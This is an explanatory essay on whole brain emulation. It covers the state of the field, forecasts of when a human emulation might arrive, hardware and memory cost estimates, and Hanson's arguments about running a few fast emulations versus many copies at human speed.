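# Brain emulations on a fixed amount of computing: a few fast ones or many at human speed

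## What brain emulations are and what the choice between speed and copies means

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to think the way that brain does. Nobody has built one of a human, or even of a mouse. An emulated human would be a worker in the form of software. An employer can hire more people but cannot make any of them think ten times faster, whereas the owner of an emulation could in principle use additional computers either to run it faster or to run more copies of it. With a fixed amount of computing, the owner must choose among a few fast emulations, many at human speed, and something in between.

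### Emulation and simulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that, given the same inputs and starting conditions as a brain, produces the same outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation also matches the outputs, but it need not carry out the same steps. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), adopts this distinction, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. Computer models of brains are common, but most of them are not emulations.

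A large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, may imitate a person's style and opinions very well if it is trained on their diary. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This matters a good deal for using emulations to do research, since a person's past writings do not cover new problems.

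How much biological detail an emulation needs is unsettled. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons, but they reached no consensus on which physical features or scales someone would have to capture to read memories. The final version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli and colleagues, still sets a minimum. A model counts as an emulation only if it covers approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), distinguishes types of cell, treats each neuron at least as a single point that collects inputs and fires, and runs on the timescale of that firing. "Whole brain" means 95% of the neurons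 across 95% of the volume, up from 90% of the neurons in the preprint. Faithfulness is measured separately, so a model can meet the minimum and still reproduce the brain poorly.

Maximilian Schons, the physician who led that project, would also require plasticity, the changes that activity makes in the brain's wiring. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he writes that he knows of no model of any animal that has all the components he lists. Of these components, a research project would need plasticity most. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a model with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories.

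### What exists so far

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and scientists spent five years mapping their connections. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used this map to build a model. They sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and found firing patterns that matched recordings from live flies reasonably well. The model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, but Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the simulation and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn.

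In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a fruit fly's whole brain. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, which then showed several behaviours. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, objected that viral posts of this kind bypass scientific rigour, and asked for agreed definitions and criteria of success. The objection is fair, because a virtual body that moves like a fly doesn't establish that the model reproduces the causes of a fly's behaviour, as the definition of an emulation requires.

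Work on mammal brains is still at the demonstration stage. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model that an American and Japanese team ran on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It covers only the cortex, and a whole mouse brain has some 70 million neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain, but had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. According to Schons, the scan was a million times too coarse to show a single cell. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. By the definitions above, this is a rough simulation.

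Better computers alone would not close the gap. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No laboratory has recorded the activity of every neuron in a whole brain, in any species. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons of a worm that has only about 300. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that checkers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang reaches a similar conclusion. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the review, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the fidelity of any copy depends on how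 much of a living brain scientists can measure, and a synapse-level map of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means.

Stanford University's "digital twin" of the human brain, announced in November 2026, would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford will train it on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields. Functional MRI, which measures blood flow, cannot resolve individual neurons. The twin may predict brain activity well without reproducing the wiring that causes it.

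### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimate. If someone first succeeds with an animal of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he thinks either project could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He calls his figures optimistic, and when he extrapolates from today's equipment prices, he gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, more than his estimate for the whole emulation. In 2023 he thought the idea absurd, but he changed his mind because the cost of such maps was falling. That year the Wellcome Trust estimated that the human labour of checking a mouse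 map would cost $7–21 billion, whereas Schons now sees a way to produce the whole map for $100 million.

Others expect a longer wait. The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues put a worm emulation around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Fewer than one in eight of the people contacted replied, so the medians may not represent the profession, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of some 75 years between the human date and Schons's central date. Public forecasters fall in between. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer of 173 forecasters to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 in late 2025. Shortly before, when the median was almost the same, the site showed a range from December 2041 to 2204. An older model, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*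 (2014), gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle with an author on the 2025 survey of the field, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably still a few decades away.

These dates may also make the prospect seem closer than it is, because they do not all refer to the same achievement. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with no particular person's memories or character, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Making a thousand copies of one outstanding physicist would require a further step, for which Schons gives no date.

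### Speed factor, copies and thinking-years

The speed factor, s, is the amount of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) that passes per unit of calendar time. At s = 1, an emulation thinks at human speed. The Fudan simulation ran at s = 1/120, so one second of brain activity took two minutes. At s = 1,000, an emulation would experience about 2.7 years each calendar day.

A copy is a second running instance of the same emulation. In *The Age of Em*, the most detailed attempt to describe a society of emulations, the economist Hanson (2016) assumes that copies start with the same memories and mental habits, then diverge as they have different experiences. An owner therefore needs to train only one emulation, for example by teaching it a subject for five subjective years, and can then copy it as often as the hardware allows.

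The natural unit for comparing one fast emulation with many slow ones is the thinking-year, which is one subjective year of one emulation. If n emulations each run at s times human speed, they produce n × s thinking-years per calendar year.

Now let the owner have C units of computing, and let one emulation at human speed use c of them. If cost is proportional to speed, an emulation at speed factor s uses c × s units, and n of them use n × c × s. Spending the whole stock means that n × c × s = C, or

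n × s = C / c.

The right-hand side contains neither n nor s. However the owner divides the hardware, the yearly output in thinking-years comes out the same. With 1,000 units, and one unit per emulation at human speed, the possibilities include these:

| Emulations (n) | Speed factor (s) | Thinking-years per calendar year | Subjective time each one lives through in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 year |
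| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 years |

### Serial and parallel work

The rows differ in the order in which the thinking can happen. If a 1,000-page novel already exists and someone wants it in another language, a thousand translators can take a page each. At an hour a page, they finish in about an hour, plus some time to agree on wording. This is parallel work, because the pages can be translated at the same time. Writing the novel is mostly serial work, in which each step needs the result of the last. The author cannot write the scene where the will turns up before deciding who died. If one author needs two years to write a novel, a thousand authors at human speed can write a thousand novels in two years, but they cannot finish one any sooner. One author at s = 1,000 needs about seventeen and a half hours.

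A single fast translator at s = 1,000 also finishes the thousand pages in an hour, working through them one after another. By this simple arithmetic, the fast worker never takes longer than the copies and finishes serial work far sooner, so any case for copies has to rest on something the arithmetic leaves out.

For a state that obtained emulations before its rivals, the difference could be large. Its lead would last until others built or stole their own, and its computers would be limited for at least that long. If the lead is two years and the stock is the 1,000 units of the table, the state gets 2,000 thinking-years however it divides the hardware. At human speed it cannot complete any chain of dependent steps longer than two subjective years, while at s = 1,000 the chain could be 2,000 subjective years long. It therefore matters whether a weapons programme contains such long chains. The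 stock could also be much smaller than 1,000 units. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates, with an AI model's help, that 1% of the world's AI processors at the end of 2026 would run about twenty emulations at human speed. The same post raises a doubt about the whole question, since its author expects general-purpose AI to come first and to do intellectual work far more cheaply than any emulation.

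The result that a few fast emulations and many human-speed ones produce equal output depends on three assumptions: that the computing an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, that delays do not limit output, and that a year of thinking is equally useful whichever emulation does it. Hanson holds that the proportionality probably extends to at least a million times human speed, whereas the LessWrong post puts the limit on current hardware at about five times. If the computing needed rises faster than speed, the bottom row of the table yields fewer than 1,000 thinking-years.

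Delays arise inside the emulated brain because its parts run on different processors and must exchange signals. They also arise when the emulation waits for the outside world. At a speedup of s = 1,000, an hour spent waiting for a colleague's reply or an instrument's reading lasts almost six subjective weeks.

A thinking-year measures time, not achievement, so equal numbers of thinking-years are not necessarily interchangeable. Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible with experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, so the lone emulation in the bottom row would stop being competitive before the first calendar year ended. The thousand copies in the top row all start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and may well spend the year making the same mistake.

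## What an emulation costs to run, and how the cost rises with speed

The number of copies can be traded for speed at a constant rate only if an emulation that runs twice as fast needs exactly twice the hardware. Whether it does depends on which part of the hardware runs out first. Doubling the speed doubles the arithmetic and the traffic between each processor and its memory, but the memory needed stays the same size, because a brain has no more synapses when it thinks faster. Adding up the hardware needed at human speed helps show which of these matters most.

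### Counting the operations

A brain simulation advances in time steps, often 0.1 millisecond long, so each second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. At each step the computer calculates a new state for every neuron and synapse. The amount of arithmetic depends on how many there are and how detailed the model of each one is.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed to run two neuron models. The less demanding one treats a neuron as a single point that adds up incoming current, slowly leaks charge and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The more demanding one divides each neuron into five connected compartments, so that its branches can respond separately from its body. It uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to track the opening and closing of ion channels in each compartment. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which spikes use up a synapse's resources,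 which then recover over time. Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form a new memory. Zanichelli and colleagues call the second model only moderately complex, and mention that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

The five-compartment model serves as the reference case here, for a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. According to the LessWrong post discussed above, which took its figures from the survey's data files, a neuron costs 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse 80,000. Per time step, that is 345 for a neuron and 8 for a synapse. Hence:

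- neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and synapses account for 98% of it. Each synapse takes little computing, but there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

The earlier estimate comes from the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation must include. The newer figure is near the bottom of that range, but it doesn't narrow the range because it applies to one level of detail and doesn't show that this level is enough. The finest levels require an impractical amount of computing. Simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover a few millionths of a second at most, even on very powerful machines.

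An emulation at human speed, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, needs about 209,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing computing capacity. This assumes the simulation runs on the chip's general-purpose cores, which manage about 67 trillion operations a second at ordinary 32-bit precision. The H100's higher headline speed comes from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, and a simulation can't use them because a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, using its theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second. At that peak, one emulation would need about a seventh of Colossus, but on the general-purpose cores it would need slightly more than two clusters of that size.

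Even this figure is too low, because the processors also have to fetch the data. If every synapse has 16 bytes of state and the simulation reads all of it at every step, the processors must move 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) a second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so moving the data alone would take nine million of them. The post's author cuts this tenfold, arguing that data used together are often stored together, and arrives at 400,000 to one million processors, but cites no source for the reduction.

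### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Neurons in the cortex fire roughly one to five times a second. A simulation that visits each synapse 10,000 times a second therefore finds, on more than 99.9% of its visits, that nothing has happened. An event-driven simulation leaves a synapse alone between spikes. When a spike does arrive, the program works out in one go how far the synapse has drifted since the last one, which it can do because the drift has an exact formula. Suppose that after the last spike a fraction x of the synapse's resources remained, and that they recover with time constant τ. After an interval Δt the available fraction is

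1 − (1 − x) × e^(−Δt/τ).

Evaluating this once replaces thousands of small steps. The post estimates that the whole update takes about 100 operations: three such exponentials at roughly 25 operations each, a few more to apply the spike, and some bookkeeping. At one spike a second, a synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. At three spikes a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

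The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because a neuron's voltages change continuously and must still be updated at every time step. Synapses now take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and neurons still take 3 × 10¹⁷, so the total falls about 44-fold. Neurons' share of the operations rises from 2% to 95%. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of several orders of magnitude for every organism they consider, even when the neurons are still updated at every step. On these counts, that is too optimistic for a human brain, because the neurons' operations alone keep the saving below 50-fold.

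Real processors would lose some of this saving. When a neuron fires, its 2,000 or so target synapses are scattered across memory, and in one benchmark on a single processor the penalty for such scattered work was about threefold. Sending spikes between thousands of machines might reduce the saving by another factor of two to five, but no published benchmark covers that scale. The post uses a range of 10 to 50 times for the saving, with 25 as its central value. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the gains shrink in dense networks with high firing rates, and that most current software doesn't support event-driven updates.

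### Memory sets the minimum

An idle synapse needs almost no arithmetic in an event-driven simulation, but the computer must still store its data. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes about 34,000 H100s. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the data, because the computer must also record each synapse's recent activity and the changes under way in it. Storing most of these numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 H100s. By the post's estimate, the arithmetic would need only about 5,000. The emulation is therefore memory-bound, meaning that its memory needs determine how much hardware it requires.

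The post's high case is 40,000 H100s. Its central case of 20,000 and low case of 10,000 both rely on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses. Cutting memory from 3.5 petabytes to 2 would remove about 40% of synapses, and cutting it to 1 would remove about 70%. The author acknowledges that nobody has validated pruning for biologically detailed simulations. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of an emulation, which requires an accurate map of the synapses. Even the high case could be too low. If the plasticity records have to stay at 32 bits, the total rises to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 H100s.

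Existing simulators provide an independent check on the post's range. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, found that peak memory use in very large models depends mainly on the number of connections. In their main runs, each processor had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 67,000 such processors, which together have as much memory as about 54,000 H100s. A denser setting that they also tried would reduce this to about 36,000 H100s. Both figures support the upper part of the post's range, but they are long extrapolations, since the largest run had 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1.5% of the assumed human total.

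The total number of synapses is uncertain, and the memory needed is proportional to it. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, assume 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain. Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex, which implies about 350 trillion for the cortex alone. Using 350 trillion instead of 100 trillion would require 3.5 times as much hardware.

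CerebroSim simulates the whole human brain, with 86 billion simple point neurons, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Little of the work is arithmetic. In the largest run, on 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes, the program sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak. The brain did not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes. To save memory, Feng and colleagues had the program regenerate synapses from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the original.

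An emulation could not avoid storing its synapses in this way. The method works only because the simulation's synapses are generated from a statistical recipe and never change. A particular person's synapses follow no such recipe and change with learning, so the computer has to store every one. According to Golosio and colleagues, the software behind the human-scale simulation at Fudan University also stores no individual synapses. This is another reason not to estimate the cost of an emulation from the cost of such simulations.

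Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 each per hour costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A senior professional costs around $200 an hour, so an emulation running on them at human speed would cost about 200 times as much as hiring the person it came from.

### Why cost might follow speed

Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed over a wide range because the brain is a very parallel machine built from slow parts. Electronic circuits change state far faster than neurons do, so a single processor can emulate millions of neurons by working through them in turn. If a human brain's 86 billion neurons are split across 20,000 processors, each handles about 4.3 million. With 40,000 processors, each handles half as many and finishes every time step in half the time. The computation per second of brain time stays the same, so doubling the speed takes twice as much hardware. A process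 that ran as a single chain of steps could not be sped up this way, but the brain's neurons can be divided among many more processors.

Results from CerebroSim give some support to the idea that cost rises in proportion to speed until communication between nodes becomes the bottleneck. When Feng and colleagues ran the same whole-brain simulation on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. A simulation of half the brain had 93% efficiency on four times its smallest number of nodes. On eight times the smallest number, efficiency dropped to 71% because the program could no longer finish exchanging spikes while it did other work. These results give only relative speeds for a model with simple neurons and fixed synapses, so they do not establish how fast a full emulation could run.

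### Two million processors

Proportionality fails at the slow end, as Hanson himself notes, because even a very slow emulation has to keep its whole mental state in memory. For a memory-bound emulation that slow end reaches up past human speed. Let M be the number of H100-equivalents that an emulation needs for memory, and a the number it needs for arithmetic per unit of speed. Then an emulation at speed factor s occupies whichever is larger, M or a × s, and a stock of C processors runs

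n = C / max(M, a × s)

emulations at once. Now suppose a state has two million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world stock that the post expects for the end of 2026. With the post's central figures, M is 20,000 and a is about 5,000. The table is arithmetic on those figures, and nobody has measured any of it.

| Speed factor (s) | H100-equivalents per emulation | Emulations (n) | Thinking-years per calendar year |
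|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 40 | 400 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 4 | 400 |

The state runs 100 emulations at any speed up to s = 4. Beyond that, each doubling of speed halves the number of copies, since n × s is constant. The last two rows also hold only if signal delays allow such speeds, but the post's ceiling on present hardware is about five times real time.

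On these figures, emulations could run at up to four times human speed without any reduction in their number. A state that ran its hundred emulations at human speed would leave three-quarters of its arithmetic capacity idle and get 100 thinking-years a year instead of 400. At the same rent, a thinking-year would cost $350 million at s = 1 and less than $90 million at s = 4. Running faster would use more electricity, but the owner has already paid for the chips.

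Changing the memory figure changes the speed at which an emulation starts to need more hardware. If an emulation needs only 10,000 H100-equivalents for memory, the stock runs 200 of them, each at up to s = 2 without extra hardware. If it needs 40,000, the stock runs 50, each at up to s = 8. At s = 10, the stock runs 40 emulations in all three cases, and the maximum in each case is 400 thinking-years a year. These figures assume that the arithmetic requirement is the same in every case. In the post, however, the high-memory case has the smallest saving from event-driven updates and the low-memory case has the largest. When memory and arithmetic vary together, an emulation starts to need more hardware near s = 4 in every case.

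The estimate of 5,000 processors per unit of speed counts one saving twice. Claude, an AI system, wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation. The appendix starts from 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is the reference case doubled to allow for long-term plasticity. It divides this by 25 for event-driven updates and by 2 for the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, then by the H100's 16-bit speed of 130 trillion operations a second. That speed already includes the saving from the switch, because it is about double the 32-bit speed. Counting the saving once gives about 9,000 processors per unit of speed, and the free range then ends near s = 2.

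Adding up the parts separately gives a check on the estimate of 5,000 processors. If neurons fire once a second, calcium levels in each synapse are updated 100 times a second, and the threefold penalty for scattered memory applies, the total is about 3,700 processors. With five spikes a second and a further threefold penalty for sending spikes between machines, it is about 9,000. So 5,000 is a defensible middle value, even though the calculation that produced it was wrong. Counting arithmetic alone, an emulation can speed up to somewhere between 2 and 5 times human speed without needing more processors.

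Memory traffic could shrink the range further, judging by the post's own numbers, although the post concludes that traffic stops mattering once updates are event-driven. At about 20 bytes per synapse, an H100 holds some four billion synapses. If each receives one spike a second and each spike means moving 64 bytes, the chip has to move about 250 gigabytes a second at human speed. Its peak is 3 terabytes a second, but the post assumes that scattered access achieves only 10 to 30% of that, or 300 to 900 gigabytes. The chip can then keep up to a speed factor of between 1.2 and 3.6. This limit is the same whether an emulation takes 10,000 processors or 40,000, because a brain with fewer stored synapses also generates less traffic. At s = 10 the state would have between 12 and 36 emulations instead of 40. If neurons fire three times a second, the free range could disappear.

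CerebroSim suggests that the worry is justified. Feng and colleagues report that memory access is the main limit on delivering spikes, and that placing the synapse tables in the fastest memory sped up delivery. Working simulators also run much slower than their arithmetic alone would allow. Golosio and colleagues simulated part of a macaque's visual system, with about four million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 older-generation processors, and each second of brain time took about 15 seconds to simulate. They attribute most of the delay in simulations of this kind to exchanging spikes between machines.

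The free range also depends on how complicated neurons turn out to be. Once updates are event-driven, simulating neurons takes most of the arithmetic, and in the reference case it needs at least 2,300 H100-equivalents per unit of speed. With a hundred compartments per neuron instead of five, it would need about 46,000, which is more than the memory requires. Arithmetic rather than memory would then set the hardware requirement even at human speed, so any increase in speed would reduce the number of copies.

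Arithmetic speed, however, has grown faster than memory speed or capacity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold. The American supercomputer El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory. A state that buys its processors in the 2040s will probably have even more arithmetic to spare per gigabyte than the example assumes, though memory traffic will be a bigger problem.

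### Very slow emulations

An emulation at a tenth of human speed occupies the same 20,000 processors as one at four times human speed (s = 4), so each of its thinking-years costs forty times as much. It makes more sense to store the emulation and wake it when needed. Keeping its two petabytes in ordinary cloud storage, at $20 per terabyte a month, costs about $40,000 a month, the same as running it for one hour.

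Storage also offers a way around the limit of 100 copies. Four emulations could share one set of 20,000 processors, each running at s = 4 for six hours a day while the other three are in storage. Each would experience 24 subjective hours a day, so it would average human speed. To switch emulations, every processor would write out 80 gigabytes and read in another 80, which takes under three seconds at 60 gigabytes a second, a typical rate between such a chip and its server. The servers would need enough room to hold the stored copies. The state could then keep 400 emulations going at an average of human speed, although only 100 would run at once. Emulations on different shifts could leave each other notes but not hold a conversation. The scheme depends on hardware that can reach s = 4. If memory traffic limits s to 1.2, there is little time left for a second shift.

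### Faster clocks

Adding processors can speed up an emulation, and so can running the same processors at a higher clock rate, but a higher clock rate raises the cost faster than the speed. The power a chip spends on switching is roughly proportional to V² × f, where V is the voltage and f the clock rate. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and near the top of a chip's range the voltage has to rise about as fast as the clock rate. Power then grows with the cube of the clock rate, and the energy for each operation grows with its square. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. Under this idealised rule, it would draw nearly 1,400 watts at a 25% higher clock rate and 5,600 watts at double the clock rate, and all of that heat would have to leave a piece of silicon about three centimetres across.

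An owner would therefore add processors first, and raise the clock speed only once more processors stopped helping. Even then, a faster clock does little for an emulation that spends its time waiting for memory. Hanson expects the premium for speed to keep growing as an emulation nears its hardware's top speed, so that past a certain point each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost.

Slowing the clock saves energy because the chip can then run at a lower voltage. At half the clock rate and half the voltage, each operation takes a quarter of the energy. The savings are limited because transistors stop switching reliably below a certain voltage and leak some current even when idle. Still, a state with plenty of chips but too little electricity would get more thinking from the same power by running many emulations on slow clocks than a few on fast ones.

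Brief bursts of speed may be an exception. Hanson points out that they could be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat and release it afterwards. For a longer burst, the owner would have to move the emulation to faster hardware, which means copying a couple of petabytes each way.

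## Estimates that emulations could run a thousand or a million times faster

An owner can trade copies for speed only while adding processors still makes an emulation faster. Published estimates of the speed at which this stops range from five times human speed on present hardware, in the LessWrong post, to a million times or more, from Hanson. Hanson's figure comes from two short calculations, one of how fast signals travel and one of how fast circuits compute.

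### How fast signals travel

Hanson sets out both calculations in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. Nerve fibres in the human brain carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. Dividing one by the other gives

- for the fastest fibres: 150,000,000 / 120 = 1.25 million
- for the slowest fibres: 150,000,000 / 0.5 = 300 million

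Hanson rounds this to between one million and 300 million, and takes it as the maximum speedup if signal delay is the limiting factor.

The arithmetic is right, but the two ends of the range describe different fibres in the same brain, not uncertainty about a single number. An emulation has to deliver all of its signals on time, so the lower figure is the limit unless a brain can tolerate delays on its fastest connections. Suppose two regions lie 15 centimetres apart, roughly the length of a brain. A fast fibre carries a signal between them in 1.25 milliseconds, and a circuit does it in one nanosecond. If the emulation runs at more than 1.25 million times human speed, that signal arrives late, even if the signals that slower fibres carry in the brain would still arrive on time.

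Hanson states his main assumption, which is that the hardware is the size of a brain. Hardware half as long would let the emulation run twice as fast. Spreading the processors across a hall 150 metres long, a thousand times the length of a brain, would lower the limit from 1.25 million times human speed to 1,250. Hanson also counts only the time a signal spends in the wire, not the time that chips and switches take to pass it on.

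### How fast circuits compute

A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs. The fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), about 13 billion times faster, which he rounds to 10 billion. One switching operation cannot reproduce a neuron, however, so everything depends on how many cycles a program needs to emulate one firing. Hanson supposes 10,000:

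- time per firing: 10,000 × 1.5 picoseconds = 15 nanoseconds
- speedup: 20 milliseconds / 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million

The arithmetic is again correct. The weak point is the 10,000 cycles, which Hanson offers as an example and supports only by remarking that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. The speedup is inversely proportional to this number, so a program ten times as long would give a speedup of 130,000.

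Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million operations per second of brain time, or 69,000 in 20 milliseconds. A circuit that did one operation per cycle would need about seven times as many cycles as Hanson allows, and the speedup would drop to about 190,000. With a hundred compartments per neuron, the speedup would be nearer 10,000. Dividing each neuron among several circuits might recover some of the lost speed, though the circuits would then have to wait for one another.

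No processor has a clock cycle as short as 1.5 picoseconds, because a signal has to pass through a whole chain of transistors in each cycle. A chip like the H100 runs at about two billion cycles a second, or one every 500 picoseconds. At that rate 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the speedup is 4,000. Hanson's calculation also gives every neuron its own circuit, so a human brain would need 86 billion circuits. A circuit that took turns among a thousand neurons would serve each of them a thousand times more slowly.

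### "Top cheap" speed

Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which an emulation's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. An emulation could run faster, but its owner would get fewer thinking-years from the same hardware, which an owner in a great hurry might accept. Hanson estimates the top cheap speed at a million times human speed, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. If they are not, he accepts that it could be lower.

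High speeds are "cheap" only in the sense that a year of thinking costs no more at high speed than at low speed, and the total cost can still be enormous. At about 5,000 H100-equivalents per unit of speed, one emulation at s = 1,000,000 would need five billion of them, more than a hundred times the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. At 700 watts each, they would draw 3.5 terawatts, about the average output of all the world's power stations. Even s = 1,000 would take five million processors. The state with two million could run one emulation at s = 400 at most, using its whole stock, if signal delay allowed it.

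Keith Henson, whose article Hanson discusses in the blog post *Henson On Ems*, estimates that emulations could run a million times faster than human brains, and thinks the limit may be a hundred times higher. He puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles a second, judging by human reaction times, and compares it with hardware running at 200 million. Each emulation would be a cube 10 centimetres across that draws 20 kilowatts. He expects the cubes to sit deep in the ocean, where a litre of water a second would carry off each one's heat and warm by about 5 °C.

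The cooling calculation is correct, but 20 kilowatts is a bold assumption. Keith Henson's hardware would use a thousand times the power of a human brain to run a million times faster, and so a thousandth of the energy for the same thought. On the estimate that human speed takes 5,000 processors, H100s would use about 175,000 times as much energy as a brain. Hanson also expects emulations to need much less energy than brains at the same speed, because he assumes reversible hardware, which avoids most of the usual losses by never erasing information and by switching gradually. The saving depends on switching gradually, so a designer who wants the fastest circuits must give up some of it. Even with such hardware, he expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of a city of emulations.

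Keith Henson points out that 200 megahertz is slow for modern hardware. That speed is enough only if each cycle does everything the brain does in a two-hundredth of a second. Keith Henson allows four cycles for the 20 milliseconds a neuron takes to react, while Hanson allows 10,000. Both estimate a speedup of about a million because Keith Henson's cycles are more than 3,000 times as long.

### Why Hanson expects a typical speed of a thousand

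Keith Henson argues that emulations would run as fast as their hardware allowed, because quick thinking is attractive and everyone would compete to seem clever. Hanson disagrees, arguing that sexual competition would affect emulations little because they reproduce by copying, and that a mind running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which most could not afford.

He forecasts that people would choose to run most emulations at a thousand times human speed. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, he puts the common speed "within a factor of four of 1000", which means between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The hardware doesn't determine this speed, because where cost is proportional to speed, employers choose a speed for reasons other than hardware cost.

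One reason not to run much slower than s = 1,000 is that jobs would change before an emulation's career was over, since Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. At s = 1,000, a calendar month lasts 83 subjective years, enough for a long career. The main reason not to run much faster is that signal delays would prevent natural conversation across a city. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times the one below, with managers and programmers at the faster levels. He also expects typical speeds to fall gradually later, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

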